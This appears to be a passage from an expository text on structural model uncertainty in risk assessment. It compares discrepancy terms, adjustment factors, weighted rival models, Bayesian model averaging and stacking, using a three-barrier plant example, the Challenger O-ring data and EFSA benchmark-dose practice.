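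The analyst wants to know β, whose true value is 0.65. Without a discrepancy function, 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.571 and the standard deviation 0.012. The extra data hardly changed the estimate but made the analyst far more confident in it, so the true value went from 3 standard deviations away to more than 6. The estimate also depended on the range of efforts observed. With unlimited data, it would converge to 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and to 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

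Adding a discrepancy function with an average of zero improved some of these results. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, well inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, outside that range, more data did not improve the predictions. The distribution for β was much wider and no longer tightened around a wrong value, but it still missed 0.65.

But β and δ can compensate for each other. For any value of β, some curve δ makes the sum fit the observations perfectly, so the assessor cannot tell from the observations which pair is right. The three-barrier plant has the same problem. If the assessor knew only that y was 0.0107, structure A would fit equally well with each barrier failing one time in ten and F equal to 10.7, or with each barrier failing 22 times in 100 and F equal to 1. Testing each barrier separately would show which is right, but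 the parameters of a computer model are often impossible to measure separately.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value of β only when they used realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. According to O'Hagan, they specified that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort, starts out flat and then slopes downwards. Someone who knows that the machine loses more work to friction as the effort rises can justify those conditions, but risk assessors often don't know what their computer model lacks, and so have no basis for specifying such conditions. Predicting beyond the data is even harder, because it requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has observed it.

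### Discrepancies inside the model

The error of a whole model is hard to judge, partly because so many assumptions contribute to it. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, break the calculation into steps and judge the error of each. They ask whether each step's formula would give the true answer if all its inputs were true. If it might not, they insert an uncertain discrepancy term, either additive or multiplicative.

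Structure A has two such places. The product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ gives the true probability that all three barriers fail only if the barriers are independent, so the product needs a factor F. The failure of all three barriers gives the true probability of a release only if there is no way round them, so the result needs an additive term E:

y = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × F + E

Setting F = 10.7 and E = 0 reproduces the result for the shared cause, and setting F = 1 and E = 0.005 reproduces the result for the bypass. The assessor still has to find distributions for F and E, but this is a more specific task than judging how wrong the whole risk model could be.

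Strong and colleagues applied the method to a British model of whether doctors should prescribe exercise. The model compares prescribing exercise with doing nothing by calculating the value of the health gained minus the extra cost, with a year of life in full health valued at £20,000. It includes only heart disease, stroke and diabetes. Nobody had measured the long-term costs and health of patients with and without the prescription, so the output as a whole could not be checked against data.

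With parameter uncertainty alone, the average net benefit was £247 per person and the 95 per cent interval ran from −£315 to £1,002. The probability that the prescription was worth its cost was 0.77. The researchers then added 48 discrepancy terms, each with an average of zero and most with a standard deviation of about 5 per cent of the quantity they corrected. The average stayed at £247, but the interval widened to between −£886 and £1,444, and the probability fell to 0.66.

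Eight terms stood out in a sensitivity analysis, all of them concerning the share of people who end up in each state of health. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the standard deviations in 81 combinations. They therefore re-examined that part of the model and found an assumption they thought unrealistic, that the proportion of people who keep exercising stays constant over time. They replaced it with a yearly decline in which, on average, only half of those exercising continue into the next year. The average net benefit fell to £71, and the probability that the prescription was worth its cost fell to 0.59.

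The researchers could thus tell from the discrepancy terms which part of the model needed work, but not whether the estimated benefit was too high or too low. A discrepancy term with a nonzero mean would have shifted the result, but using one would have meant judging that their own model was wrong in a particular direction. They learned the direction of the error by changing the model's structure.

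The widening of the interval also depends on the assumption that errors for people with and without the prescription vary independently, which the 81 combinations did not test. The net benefit comes from small differences between the two groups, so if the same error affected both, much of it would cancel. Strong and colleagues describe their own judgements about the discrepancies as fairly crude and consider the method most useful for finding weak points in a model.

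### Predicting the effect of a safety measure

An assessor may also need to know how much a safety improvement would reduce the risk, and a factor that is correct for the present plant may be wrong for the modified one. Suppose the shared cause is real and a factor of 10.7 gives the correct figure of 0.0107 for the present plant. A fourth barrier would cut structure A's output to 0.0001, which the same factor would adjust to 0.00107. But if the shared cause disabled the new barrier too, the true figure would still be 0.0101.

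The additive form works better in this case. An error of 0.0097 also gives 0.0107 for the present plant, and it gives 0.0098 with the fourth barrier, which is close to the true value. But a correction that is exactly right for the present plant may still contain no information about which cause to remove. Separating the power supplies could reduce the true probability from 0.0107 to 0.0007 if it removed the shared cause completely. Structure A contains no power supply, so its output would not change, and the assessor would have no reason to change F or E, so the calculated benefit would be zero.

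### Where a factor is enough

These failures matter less when the assessor needs only a prediction and has a reference model with a long record under similar conditions. An engineer who wants to know whether a temperature will stay below a limit can correct the code's prediction with a factor learned from past tests, without knowing why the code was wrong in those tests. The machine example supports this use, since the corrected predictions were good within the range of the data even though the estimate of β was not.

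The method also requires little extra work. Applying a factor to the final result adds one multiplication, and Strong and colleagues see needing to build only one model as an important advantage. If the analyst puts adjustment terms inside the model, they also learn which parts are worth further work.

Records of severe accidents are seldom long enough to estimate the factor from, so the assessor has to judge its width, usually by thinking of specific ways the reference model could be wrong. For the three-barrier plant, the figure of 10.7 came from working out structure B. An assessor who has done that can use structure B directly to calculate the effect of a fourth barrier or a separate power supply, and needs a factor only for errors that no available structure describes.

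## Listing rival models and giving them weights

An assessor who can describe several ways a plant might be arranged can compute a result for each description and give each description a weight. Zio and Apostolakis call this the alternate-hypotheses formulation. The descriptions are rival models because at most one of them is right. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

### From contested assumptions to a weighted list

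The assessor first lists the assumptions that informed people dispute. At the three-barrier plant, they dispute whether the barriers share a power supply and whether crews sometimes leave a hose connected that bypasses the barriers. Each assumption can be true or false, so there are four combinations. Structure A has neither weakness, B has only the shared supply, C has only the bypass hose, and the fourth combination has both.

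The next step is to discard combinations that cannot exist. Suppose the owner planned a refit to separate the power supplies and install the fitting that temporary hoses need, but the records do not show whether anyone did the work. Without the refit, the plant has a shared supply and nowhere to attach a hose, so structure B applies. With the refit, the supplies are separate, and crews either always remove their hoses (structure A) or sometimes forget (structure C). The plant cannot have both a shared supply and a forgotten hose, so the fourth combination can be discarded.

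The assessor then weights the remaining structures. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the refit never happened, B gets 0.25. If there is a one in five chance that crews at a refitted plant sometimes forget a hose, C gets 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and A gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The combined distribution, or mixture, is

p(y) = Σ wₖ p(y | Mₖ)

where Mₖ is structure k and wₖ is its weight. The table uses the result for each structure with every number at its median.

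| Structure | Weight | y | Weight × y | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: independent barriers | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 14% |
| B: shared cause | 0.25 | 0.0107 | 0.0027 | 64% |
| C: bypass | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 22% |
| Mixture | 1.00 | | 0.0042 | 100% |

The mean is about four times structure A's value, although A is more likely than B and C together. B and C contribute about 86 per cent of the mean.

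The same calculation can include uncertainty about the numbers. Analysts can sometimes recast structural uncertainty as parameter uncertainty, an observation that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2016), in *Model Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, credit to Apostolakis and Wu, and also to Buslik. Here the extra parameter specifies which of the three structures applies. In each Monte Carlo run, the computer first draws a structure, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and then draws the numbers for that structure. With the same spread for each number as before, y has a mean of 0.0048, a median of 0.002 and a 90 per cent interval from about 0.0004 to 0.015.

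Ten disputed assumptions with two settings each would give 1,024 combinations, so assessors also need a way to keep the list short. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model and Parameter Uncertainty* (2004) cites the hydrologists Neuman and Wierenga, who recommend a fairly small set of the simplest models that seem plausible beforehand and explain the data acceptably. Key data should support each model, and as many experts as possible should help draw up the list.

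The same report warns that a list that is too short understates the uncertainty. If the assessor left out structure B, the weights of A and C would become 0.80 and 0.20, and the mean would fall to 0.002. That figure would be right if an inspection had found separate power supplies, but without that inspection the assessor has no grounds for it.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later sponsored a full-scale application at Hanford, a former plutonium production site beside the Columbia River. *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model, Parameter, and Scenario Uncertainty* (2007) models how uranium moves through the groundwater there. The researchers considered alternative descriptions of how the properties of the ground vary from place to place, how the river changes over time and how uranium sticks to the sediment. They combined these into eight models and gave each a starting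 weight based on how consistent it seemed with what was already known.

### Reporting each result as well as the mixture

None of the three structures gives the mean value of 0.0042. If the regulator's limit were 0.005, the mean would be below it, but there would still be a 40 per cent chance that the plant exceeds the limit, because B and C both give results above it. Readers of a report that contained only the mean would not see this.

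The separate results also help the owner choose a safety measure. A fourth barrier would cut structure A's value tenfold but would lower the mean only from 0.0042 to 0.0034, because it does little under B or C. Separating the power supplies would lower the mean to 0.0017 if it removed the shared cause completely. An adjustment factor on structure A could not show this benefit.

The owner might also pay for an inspection before spending money on either. The mean would fall to 0.002 if the inspector found separate supplies and rise to 0.0107 if the inspector found a shared one. The wide gap between these results is a reason to inspect.

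Some decision-makers are more averse to uncertainty about which model is correct than to ordinary chance. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a criterion for such people that values an action under each model and then combines the values, so applying it requires separate results for each model.

### Rivals and causes that coexist

Averaging is correct for rival descriptions of a plant. It is wrong for two causes of harm that can both operate at the same plant, which belong under an OR gate. Suppose that a power failure would defeat all three barriers with probability 0.01 and a stray hose would do so with probability 0.005. If the plant has both weaknesses and they are independent, the probability that at least one of them defeats the barriers is

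1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) = 0.015

If the plant has exactly one of the weaknesses, and the assessor considers each equally likely to be the one, the probability is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075

An assessor who averages the probabilities of causes that coexist will understate the risk, and the error grows as the list gets longer. Ten independent causes with a probability of 0.01 each give 0.096 under an OR gate, but their average is 0.01. Putting rival models under an OR gate overstates the risk because it counts harm from arrangements that cannot exist together.

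The assessor can tell the two cases apart by asking whether one plant could have both features at once. Many calculations need both an OR gate and an average. In structure C, an OR gate joins the bypass to the failure of all three barriers, since either can cause a release at the same plant. The assessor then averages across A, B and C.

The answer can depend on a detail such as the refit. If a plant with a shared supply could also have stray hoses, the fourth combination would be possible, and its result would be 0.0157. Suppose the probability of a shared supply is still 0.25, the probability of stray hoses is still 0.15, and the two are independent. The weights are then about 0.64 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.04 for the plant with both weaknesses. The mean stays at 0.0042, because each weakness adds nearly the same amount to y whether or not the other is present. But there is now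 a 4 per cent chance of a result almost 50 per cent higher than structure B's.

The word "scenario" is not a reliable guide to whether to add or average. The frequencies of Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios are added together, but the Hanford researchers used the word for two possible futures of the Columbia River. Only one of these will happen, so they were right to average over them. They used seven years of observations to revise the weights of their eight models, but kept the initial weights of the two futures, which concerned the next 20 years.

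### What a weight means

At the plant, the weight of 0.25 on structure B is the probability that B is true. An inspector could find out whether the refit happened, so two people could bet on it and settle the bet.

A weight is harder to interpret when nobody believes any of the models is exactly right. The NRC's 2004 report includes an example with seven models of how easily air passes through fractured rock. Each is a simple formula for how the difference between measurements grows with the distance between them. A real block of rock is very unlikely to follow any of the seven exactly.

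Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, traces the difficulty to the rule that the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives add up to 1. If a probability is the chance that an alternative is true, a total of 1 means that one of them must be true. But if we know that all the models are false, each should have a probability of 0, and the weights should add up to 0.

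Statisticians have responded to this in several ways. George Box wrote that all models are false but some are useful, and used Bayesian probabilities only for the parameters of a model that other methods had shown to be useful. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi think that statisticians should not give models probabilities at all. Richard Morey and his co-authors prefer to state odds between models, and say that models are neither true nor false. Vassend objects that it is then unclear what someone believes when they give odds of 5 to 1 on one such model over another.

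False assumptions do not always cause this problem. In Vassend's example, a person weighs an object and assumes the scale's errors follow a bell curve. Even if that is not exactly right, the object still has a mass, and it makes sense to assign a probability to that mass. The probability may be inaccurate if the assumption is badly wrong. Similarly, the failure probabilities of the three barriers may not follow lognormal distributions exactly, but the plant still has either one power supply or several. A weight can be a probability of truth when it concerns a definite fact about the plant, even if the rest of the risk model is approximate.

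If every model in a set is false, a model's weight could instead be the probability that it is the best in the set. Vassend defends a version in which the probability is that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth, though he works it out only for parameter values within a fixed model. He compares it with the philosopher Jan Sprenger's proposal that such probabilities are counterfactual, expressing how confident a person would be in a model if one of the set were true. Similarly, the NRC's 2004 report describes weights updated with data as valid only in a comparative sense.

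This reading of the weights conflicts with the mixture, in which each term p(y | Mₖ) is the distribution of the result if model k is true. The best of several false models may still be quite inaccurate. Suppose the assessor is wrong about the refit and the plant has both a shared supply and stray hoses. Structure B is then the closest of the three, but it gives 0.0107 when the true figure is 0.0157. An assessor who means "best available" should therefore widen each model's distribution before averaging, for example with an adjustment factor.

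A weight might also express the chance that a model is good enough for its purpose. In the 1990s, Apostolakis proposed the phrase "probability of correctness of a model under a given context". Devooght (1998) saw possible difficulties with this and proposed measuring the distance between a model and a reference model, given what the model is for. The analyst would then choose a model by comparing the loss that its errors could cause with the cost of building or using it. At the three-barrier plant, structure A would be good enough for a regulator whose limit was 0.02, because all three structures give results below that limit. With a limit of 0.005, relying on A could lead to the wrong decision.

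The probabilities that each model is good enough for a task do not have to add up to 1, since several models may be adequate, or none. Suppose one expert gives two models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.09 and 0.06. Scaling each pair to add up to 1 produces weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases. The resulting mixtures are identical, although the second expert doubts that either model is adequate.

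When Apostolakis was writing, the field had not settled how to define model uncertainty. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proceedings of workshop I in advanced topics in risk and reliability analysis* records a meeting at Annapolis in October 1993, where separate working groups dealt with how to define model uncertainty formally, how to quantify it and what it means for decisions.

Borgonovo and colleagues draw on Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in 1971 that a scientific law is "not a statement whose truth or falsity is objectively decidable", but thought it reasonable to assess such laws with subjective probabilities. From Robert Winkler they take what they call a more pragmatic view, that separating the sources of uncertainty is worthwhile because an analyst can then see what each contributes and perhaps reduce it.

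Analysts who take a pragmatic view of weights still need to say what the weights mean. Two experts who both give a model a weight of 0.6 may disagree completely about whether it is true, and an analyst who averages their weights would not notice. Asking experts what they mean by their weights takes little effort, and from the answers the analyst also learns whether to allow for further error in each model.

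### Rival models and adjustment factors compared

Zio and Apostolakis set out both treatments for radioactive waste repositories. Their case study covers alternative models of how groundwater flows and carries contaminants through unsaturated, fractured tuff. Tuff is rock formed from volcanic ash, and "unsaturated" means its pores are only partly filled with water. Water can seep slowly through the pores or run quickly along the cracks, so assumptions about its route can strongly affect the predicted arrival time of contaminants.

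Weighting rival models and setting an adjustment factor require different knowledge. To weight the models, a geologist can use evidence from boreholes to judge whether cracks carry most of the water. To set an adjustment factor, the geologist would have to judge how far wrong a prediction for thousands of years ahead might be, with no observed errors to go by.

Zio and Apostolakis placed both treatments within a procedure led by a "technical facilitator/integrator", who guides the experts' discussion and combines their judgements. They regarded the formulas as tools for sensitivity analysis that help experts understand the models and organisers structure the questions. When the formulas are used this way, the experts can revise the weights once they see how much the results depend on each assumption.

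In the barrier example, the weighted list is equivalent to an adjustment factor on structure A that equals 1 with probability 0.60, 10.7 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.15. Its mean is 4.2. The judged lognormal factor had a mean of 2.8 and left only a 5 per cent chance of a result above structure B's. The assessor chose that 5 per cent without asking how likely a shared power supply was. Weighting the listed structures requires the assessor to estimate that probability, which here was 25 per cent.

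An assessor can always convert a weighted list into a factor in this way, but cannot recover the list from the factor, because the lognormal factor could have come from doubts about the power supply, the hoses or something else.

| Situation | More suitable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts dispute specific assumptions | Rival models | Experts can judge each assumption on its own evidence |
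| The owner must choose between safety measures | Rival models | The assessor can calculate each measure's effect under every structure |
| A model has a long record under similar conditions | Adjustment factor | Past errors include the effects of causes that nobody has identified |
| The budget allows only one model | Adjustment factor | The assessor can correct its output without building another |
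| Every available model is a rough approximation | Both | Weights cover the choice of model, and a factor on each result covers the remaining error |

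## Weighting rival models by data: Bayesian model averaging

The weights for the three-barrier plant came from judgements about a refit and forgetful crews. A plant that has run for some years also has a record of what happened each time it needed its barriers. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses such a record to revise the weights, then averages the models' predictions with them.

### How a record changes the weights

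Let D be the record, Mₖ one of the rival models, θₖ its parameters and y the quantity to predict. BMA consists of three formulas:

p(y | D) = Σ p(y | Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D)

p(Mₖ | D) ∝ p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ)

p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

The first formula is the same mixture as before, except that the weights now depend on the data. The second is Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "proportional to". The assessor multiplies each prior weight p(Mₖ) by the probability of the data under that model, called the marginal likelihood, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The third formula gives the marginal likelihood by averaging over the parameters' possible values.

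Suppose the plant's initiating event has occurred ten times and never led to a release. With every number at its median, the marginal likelihood is (1 − y)¹⁰, which is 0.990 for structure A, 0.898 for B and 0.942 for C. These values are so close that the weights hardly change.

| Record | A: independent barriers | B: shared cause | C: bypass | Mean of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0042 |
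| 10 demands, no release | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.0040 |
| 200 demands, no release | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0019 |
| 200 demands, one release | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.0051 |

Two hundred demands without a release cut the mean by more than half, but a single release among them would have raised the mean above its starting value. Few plants will ever have such a record. If demands occurred about once every ten years, as overfills do at the storage plant, ten would take a century and two hundred would take 2,000 years.

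A second assessor might think the refit almost certainly happened and give B a prior weight of 0.05, with 0.76 for A and 0.19 for C. This assessor's mean starts at 0.0024 and is still 0.0024 after ten demands without a release, when the first assessor's is 0.0040. After two hundred, the second assessor's mean is 0.0015 and the first's is 0.0019. For rare events, the result depends largely on the prior weights. An inspector can learn more about structure B from an afternoon spent tracing the power cables than the assessor can from two hundred demands without a release.

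Draper argues that analysts cannot count on data to correct poorly chosen prior weights. Ten yes-or-no outcomes can occur in 1,024 sequences, so a model that assumed nothing about how the outcomes are related would need 1,023 free parameters. Each additional outcome doubles the number of sequences but adds only one observation. Analysts therefore have to give most conceivable structures a weight of zero before they see any data.

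### Why flexible models pay a penalty

The marginal likelihood measures how well a model fits the data on average over its prior range of parameter values. A flexible model may fit very well at its best values and still have a low average, because that range also includes many values that fit badly.

For example, suppose that a barrier failed in 2 of 20 tests. One model fixes its failure probability at 0.1. A second model allows any value from 0 to 1 and treats all values as equally likely before the tests. The best-fitting value in the second model is also 0.1, so with that value the two models fit equally well. But the marginal likelihood is 0.0015 for the first model and 0.00025 for the second, a ratio of 6 to 1. If the barrier had failed in 6 of the 20 tests, the ratio would be more than 5 to 1 in favour of the second model.

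The size of the penalty depends on the parameter prior. If the second model allowed only values from 0 to 0.5, its marginal likelihood for 2 failures would double and the ratio would fall to 3 to 1, even though the data and the best fit would be the same. A vague prior therefore counts against a model in a comparison, although it may seem cautious when an analyst estimates a parameter within one model.

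Analysts often avoid the integral with an approximation. In the version that Draper uses,

ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | θ̂, M) − (k/2) ln(n / 2π)

where θ̂ is the best-fitting value of the parameters, k is their number and n is the number of observations. Each extra parameter divides the marginal likelihood by √(n / 2π) unless it improves the fit. The formula leaves out the parameter prior, which matters little when n is large. With a handful of observations, the analyst has to choose the prior with care and should check how much the weights depend on it.

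The penalty does not assume that simple explanations are more often true. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for that belief. The two models of the barrier can start with equal weights, and the fixed model gains weight only because it gave more probability to results like the one that occurred.

For the three-barrier plant, the integral has little effect on the weights. If each number has the same spread as in the earlier calculations, two hundred demands without a release give weights of about 0.86, 0.06 and 0.08, almost the same as when the numbers are fixed at their medians.

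### The Challenger launch

Draper applied BMA to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986. The cause was the failure of a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. The night before, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold made the rings more likely to fail. The forecast for the launch was 31°F (about −1°C), and no shuttle had launched below 53°F (about 12°C).

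Each of the 23 earlier flights had six such joints, which gave 138 observations of whether the main O-ring had eroded. It had eroded in about 7. An earlier analysis had used one structure, a logit curve relating the probability of erosion to temperature. Draper gave six structures equal prior weights and used each to calculate the probability of erosion in a joint at 31°F. Logit, probit and complementary log-log are three S-shaped curves that convert a temperature into a probability.

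| Structure | Weight after the data | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.282 | 0.971 | 0.009 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.286 | 0.900 | 0.023 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.300 | 0.854 | 0.033 |
| Logit, temperature and leak-test pressure | 0.064 | 0.878 | 0.031 |
| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.537 | 0.204 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.0003 |
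| Average | | 0.88 | 0.047 |

The fourth and fifth structures have low weights because of the penalty for flexibility. With 138 observations, an extra parameter divides the marginal likelihood by 4.7. The logit curve with temperature alone has about 4.5 times the weight of either structure, so the extra variable hardly improved the fit.

The data did count strongly against "no effect", a view that some of the people involved in the launch decision had favoured. Its weight fell from 0.167 to 0.005. Even with a prior weight of 0.9, and the rest divided equally among the other models, it would have ended below 0.2. The data were informative because they included several eroded rings and showed how erosion varied with temperature. The plant's record of ten demands without a release contains no comparable information.

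However, the data could not distinguish between the three S-shaped curves, which nearly coincide over the temperatures of past launches and diverge below them. The variance of the average is more than twice the variance under the logit curve alone, and about 30 per cent of it comes from differences between structures. The earlier analysis gave a 90 per cent interval of 0.5 to 1 for the probability of erosion, and Draper's gave 0.33 to 1. The launch was unacceptably risky on either calculation, so the decision would have been the same.

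### Averaged dose-response curves in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) routinely uses BMA. To set a safe intake for a chemical, its assessors usually start from experiments that give groups of animals different doses. They fit a curve to the results and read off the benchmark dose, which is the dose at which the response has changed by a chosen amount. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal develops a lesion, they usually choose an extra risk of 10 per cent, meaning that a tenth of the animals that would otherwise be unaffected respond.

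Several curves may fit the same experimental data but give different benchmark doses. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends averaging over a standard set of models. The set for yes-or-no outcomes has eight curves. The set for measured quantities, such as organ weight, has sixteen models: eight curves, each used with either of two assumptions about how animals vary at the same dose. All models start with equal weights unless the assessor can justify and document others. Models within a set have the same number of parameters, so the penalty for extra parameters cancels out and the final weights depend mainly on fit.

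To set a safe intake, assessors normally start from the lower end of a 90 per cent interval for the averaged benchmark dose, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true benchmark dose is lower. A curve with a small weight can determine this limit. For example, if a curve with a weight of 0.10 places the benchmark dose below all the values that the other curves allow, the lower limit is the median of that curve's distribution.

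The guidance addresses two problems that the Challenger data raise. To avoid extrapolation, it advises assessors to choose a change in response within the range observed in the experiment. To check the whole set of curves, it requires assessors to compare the best-fitting curve with a "full model" that passes exactly through the observed result at every dose. If even the best curve fits much worse than the full model, the assessor should look for the reason, such as a response that rises and then falls. More and colleagues treat the curves as statistical approximations that do not describe the underlying biology, so the method only requires one curve to be close enough, even if none is true.

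### Averaging over causal graphs

Rival structures often differ in their causal links. BMA can average over directed graphs, such as the Bayesian network for the storage plant's valves, as it can over other models. The probability that a particular arrow exists is the total weight of the graphs that contain it. The main practical difficulty is that the number of possible graphs without loops grows quickly, from 25 with three variables to 29,281 with five. With more variables, analysts usually search for the graphs with the highest weights or draw a sample of graphs.

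A deeper difficulty is that different graphs can fit every possible record equally well. The storage plant's network has an arrow from maintenance to each valve. Suppose that a rival graph for one valve reverses the arrow, because repairs to a sticking valve leave the crew no time for other maintenance. In this graph, a valve sticks with probability 0.1, and maintenance is poor with probability 0.55 if it sticks and 0.05 if it does not. These are the original numbers with maintenance and valve swapped, and both graphs give the same joint probabilities:

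| | Valve sticks | Valve works |
|---|---|---|
| Poor maintenance | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Good maintenance | 0.045 | 0.855 |

Any record of maintenance and valves therefore has the same probability under both graphs, so even a long record leaves their weights unchanged. If an analyst also treats the parameters as uncertain and gives the two graphs mismatched priors over them, the weights can change, but the change comes from the priors and is not evidence about the direction of the arrow.

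With more variables, the same problem arises whenever two graphs imply the same independences. If maintenance affects both valves, or if valve 1 affects maintenance and maintenance affects valve 2, the valves are independent once the state of maintenance is known. But if both valves affect maintenance, they are independent only until the state of maintenance is known, so a long enough record can distinguish this graph from the other two. The 25 graphs for three variables fall into 11 such groups, and observation alone can at best identify the group. More generally, Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even in an unlimited sample.

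An intervention can distinguish between graphs that observation cannot. Suppose the owner hires an outside crew that guarantees good maintenance. If poor maintenance makes valves stick, the share that stick should fall from 10 to 5 per cent. If the arrow points the other way, the share should stay at 10 per cent. If both graphs started with a weight of 0.5, the graph with an arrow from maintenance to valve would have a weight of 0.97 after 200 tests with 10 stuck valves.

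The same reasoning applies to the three-barrier plant. If records show that barriers 1 and 2 often fail together, they may share a power supply, or the failure of barrier 1 may overload barrier 2. In structure B, barrier 2 fails in about 18 of 100 cases in which barrier 1 has failed, and an overload could produce the same figure. If a test crew switched off barrier 1, barrier 2 should fail about 18 times in 100 if the cause is an overload, but only 10 times in 100 if it is the shared supply. The owner needs to know which it is, because separate power supplies would not prevent an overload.

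### When no listed model is true

Statisticians distinguish three situations, using terms from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*. In the M-closed case, one of the listed models is true. In the M-complete case, the analyst could describe a model they believe in but compares simpler ones, perhaps because the full model takes too long to run. In the M-open case, the analyst cannot write down a model they believe in.

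In the M-closed case, the weight of the true model approaches 1 as data accumulate. Otherwise, the weight usually concentrates on the listed model closest to the truth. For example, if the three-barrier plant has both a shared supply and stray hoses, a combination the assessor discarded, the true release probability is 0.0157. After 1,000 demands with 16 releases, structure B would have a weight of 0.99 if every number stayed at its median, and the averaged probability would be 0.0107. An assessor who also updated the numbers could match the observed rate by raising the probability of the shared cause to about 0.015. The assessor would then expect separate power supplies to remove nearly all the risk, but the hoses would still cause a release in 5 of 1,000 demands.

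Averaging can still improve on a single model. Draper also re-examined forecasts that a group of energy experts assembled in 1980 from ten economic models and twelve sets of assumptions about the future. Under the central assumptions, the models gave a 90 per cent range of $27 to $51 a barrel for the 1986 oil price. Draper averaged over all twelve sets using weights set by judgement, allowed for forecasting error and obtained a range of about $20 to $92. The actual price was about $13, just below the first percentile of the averaged distribution, so the average had also given too little probability to such a low price.

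When several models are about equally wrong, Bayesian model averaging can also give nearly all the weight to one of them by chance. Suppose that a component fails in half of all tests, and that one model puts its failure probability at 0.4 and another at 0.6. Neither is closer to the truth, so the sensible weights are 0.5 each. But each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each success divides them by 1.5. The numbers of failures and successes drift apart by chance, and the odds grow or shrink exponentially with the gap. After 100 tests, there is a 27 per cent chance that one of the models, whichever chance has favoured, has a weight above 0.99. After 10,000 tests, the chance is 91 per cent. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) summarizes Yang and Zhu's 2018 finding that, when models are equally wrong,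 the logarithm of the odds behaves like a random walk in large samples.

Oelrich and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two published applications. The first compared nine versions of a model of the US economy and gave one of them a weight of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate other data that might have occurred. In 35 per cent of the resamples, one version had a weight above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. The second application used causal graphs of three brain regions that process speech to find which region receives the sound first. Each region's weight was the sum of the weights of all the graphs in which it received the sound first. One region had a weight of 1.00, but when Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 people in the study, a different region sometimes received overwhelming support.

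They then derived how much the log of the odds varies from one data set to another. For two linear regression models that assume the same noise variance σ², the variance is

Var(ln B) = r × d² / σ² + ½ r² h

where B is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. The term r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one, d² is the squared distance between the two models' best predictions, and h measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The weights are therefore least reliable when the models predict very different things, are flexible in different ways and understate the noise. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, the first term doubles and the second quadruples.

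This result conflicts with common advice. Draper and his colleagues recommended "staking out the corners in model space", which means listing structures with very different consequences so that the average reflects the real range of uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues agree that this works if the analyst can also fill in the space between the corners, but they warn that overconfident weights are very likely with only a few widely spaced models.

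Structures A and B are two such corners, but here the assessor can fill the gap. Let β be the share of each barrier's failures that come from the shared cause. Then

y ≈ 0.1β + [0.1 × (1 − β)]³

Structure A has β = 0 and structure B has β = 0.1. An assessor can give β a distribution instead of choosing between these two values, and Draper often prefers this kind of continuous expansion. It helps less with structure C if the assessor is unsure whether the bypass exists.

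Analysts can use resampling as a routine check on their weights, though it takes a lot of computing time for complicated models. The check fails for the rarest events because the data may not include any. If the data consist of ten demands without a release, every resample is identical, so the weights look perfectly stable.

### Stacking

Oelrich and colleagues mention stacking as an alternative that does not necessarily end with all the weight on one model. Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman described it for Bayesian models in 2018. Stacking does not ask how probable each model is. The analyst looks for the combination of weights that would have predicted the observations best, and so chooses the weights to maximise

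Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ]

where yᵢ is one observation and D₋ᵢ is all the data except that one. Leaving it out prevents a flexible model from gaining weight by fitting observations it has already used.

Suppose the component in the earlier example fails in 5,020 of 10,000 tests. BMA gives odds of about 11 million to 1 in favour of the model with a failure probability of 0.6. Stacking gives that model a weight of 0.51 and the other 0.49. The combination predicts a failure probability of 0.502, which is almost exactly right even though neither model is true.

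Stacking works here because the truth lies between the two models. But at a plant with both a shared supply and stray hoses, releases are more frequent than any of the three structures predicts, so stacking would put all the weight on B, much as BMA does.

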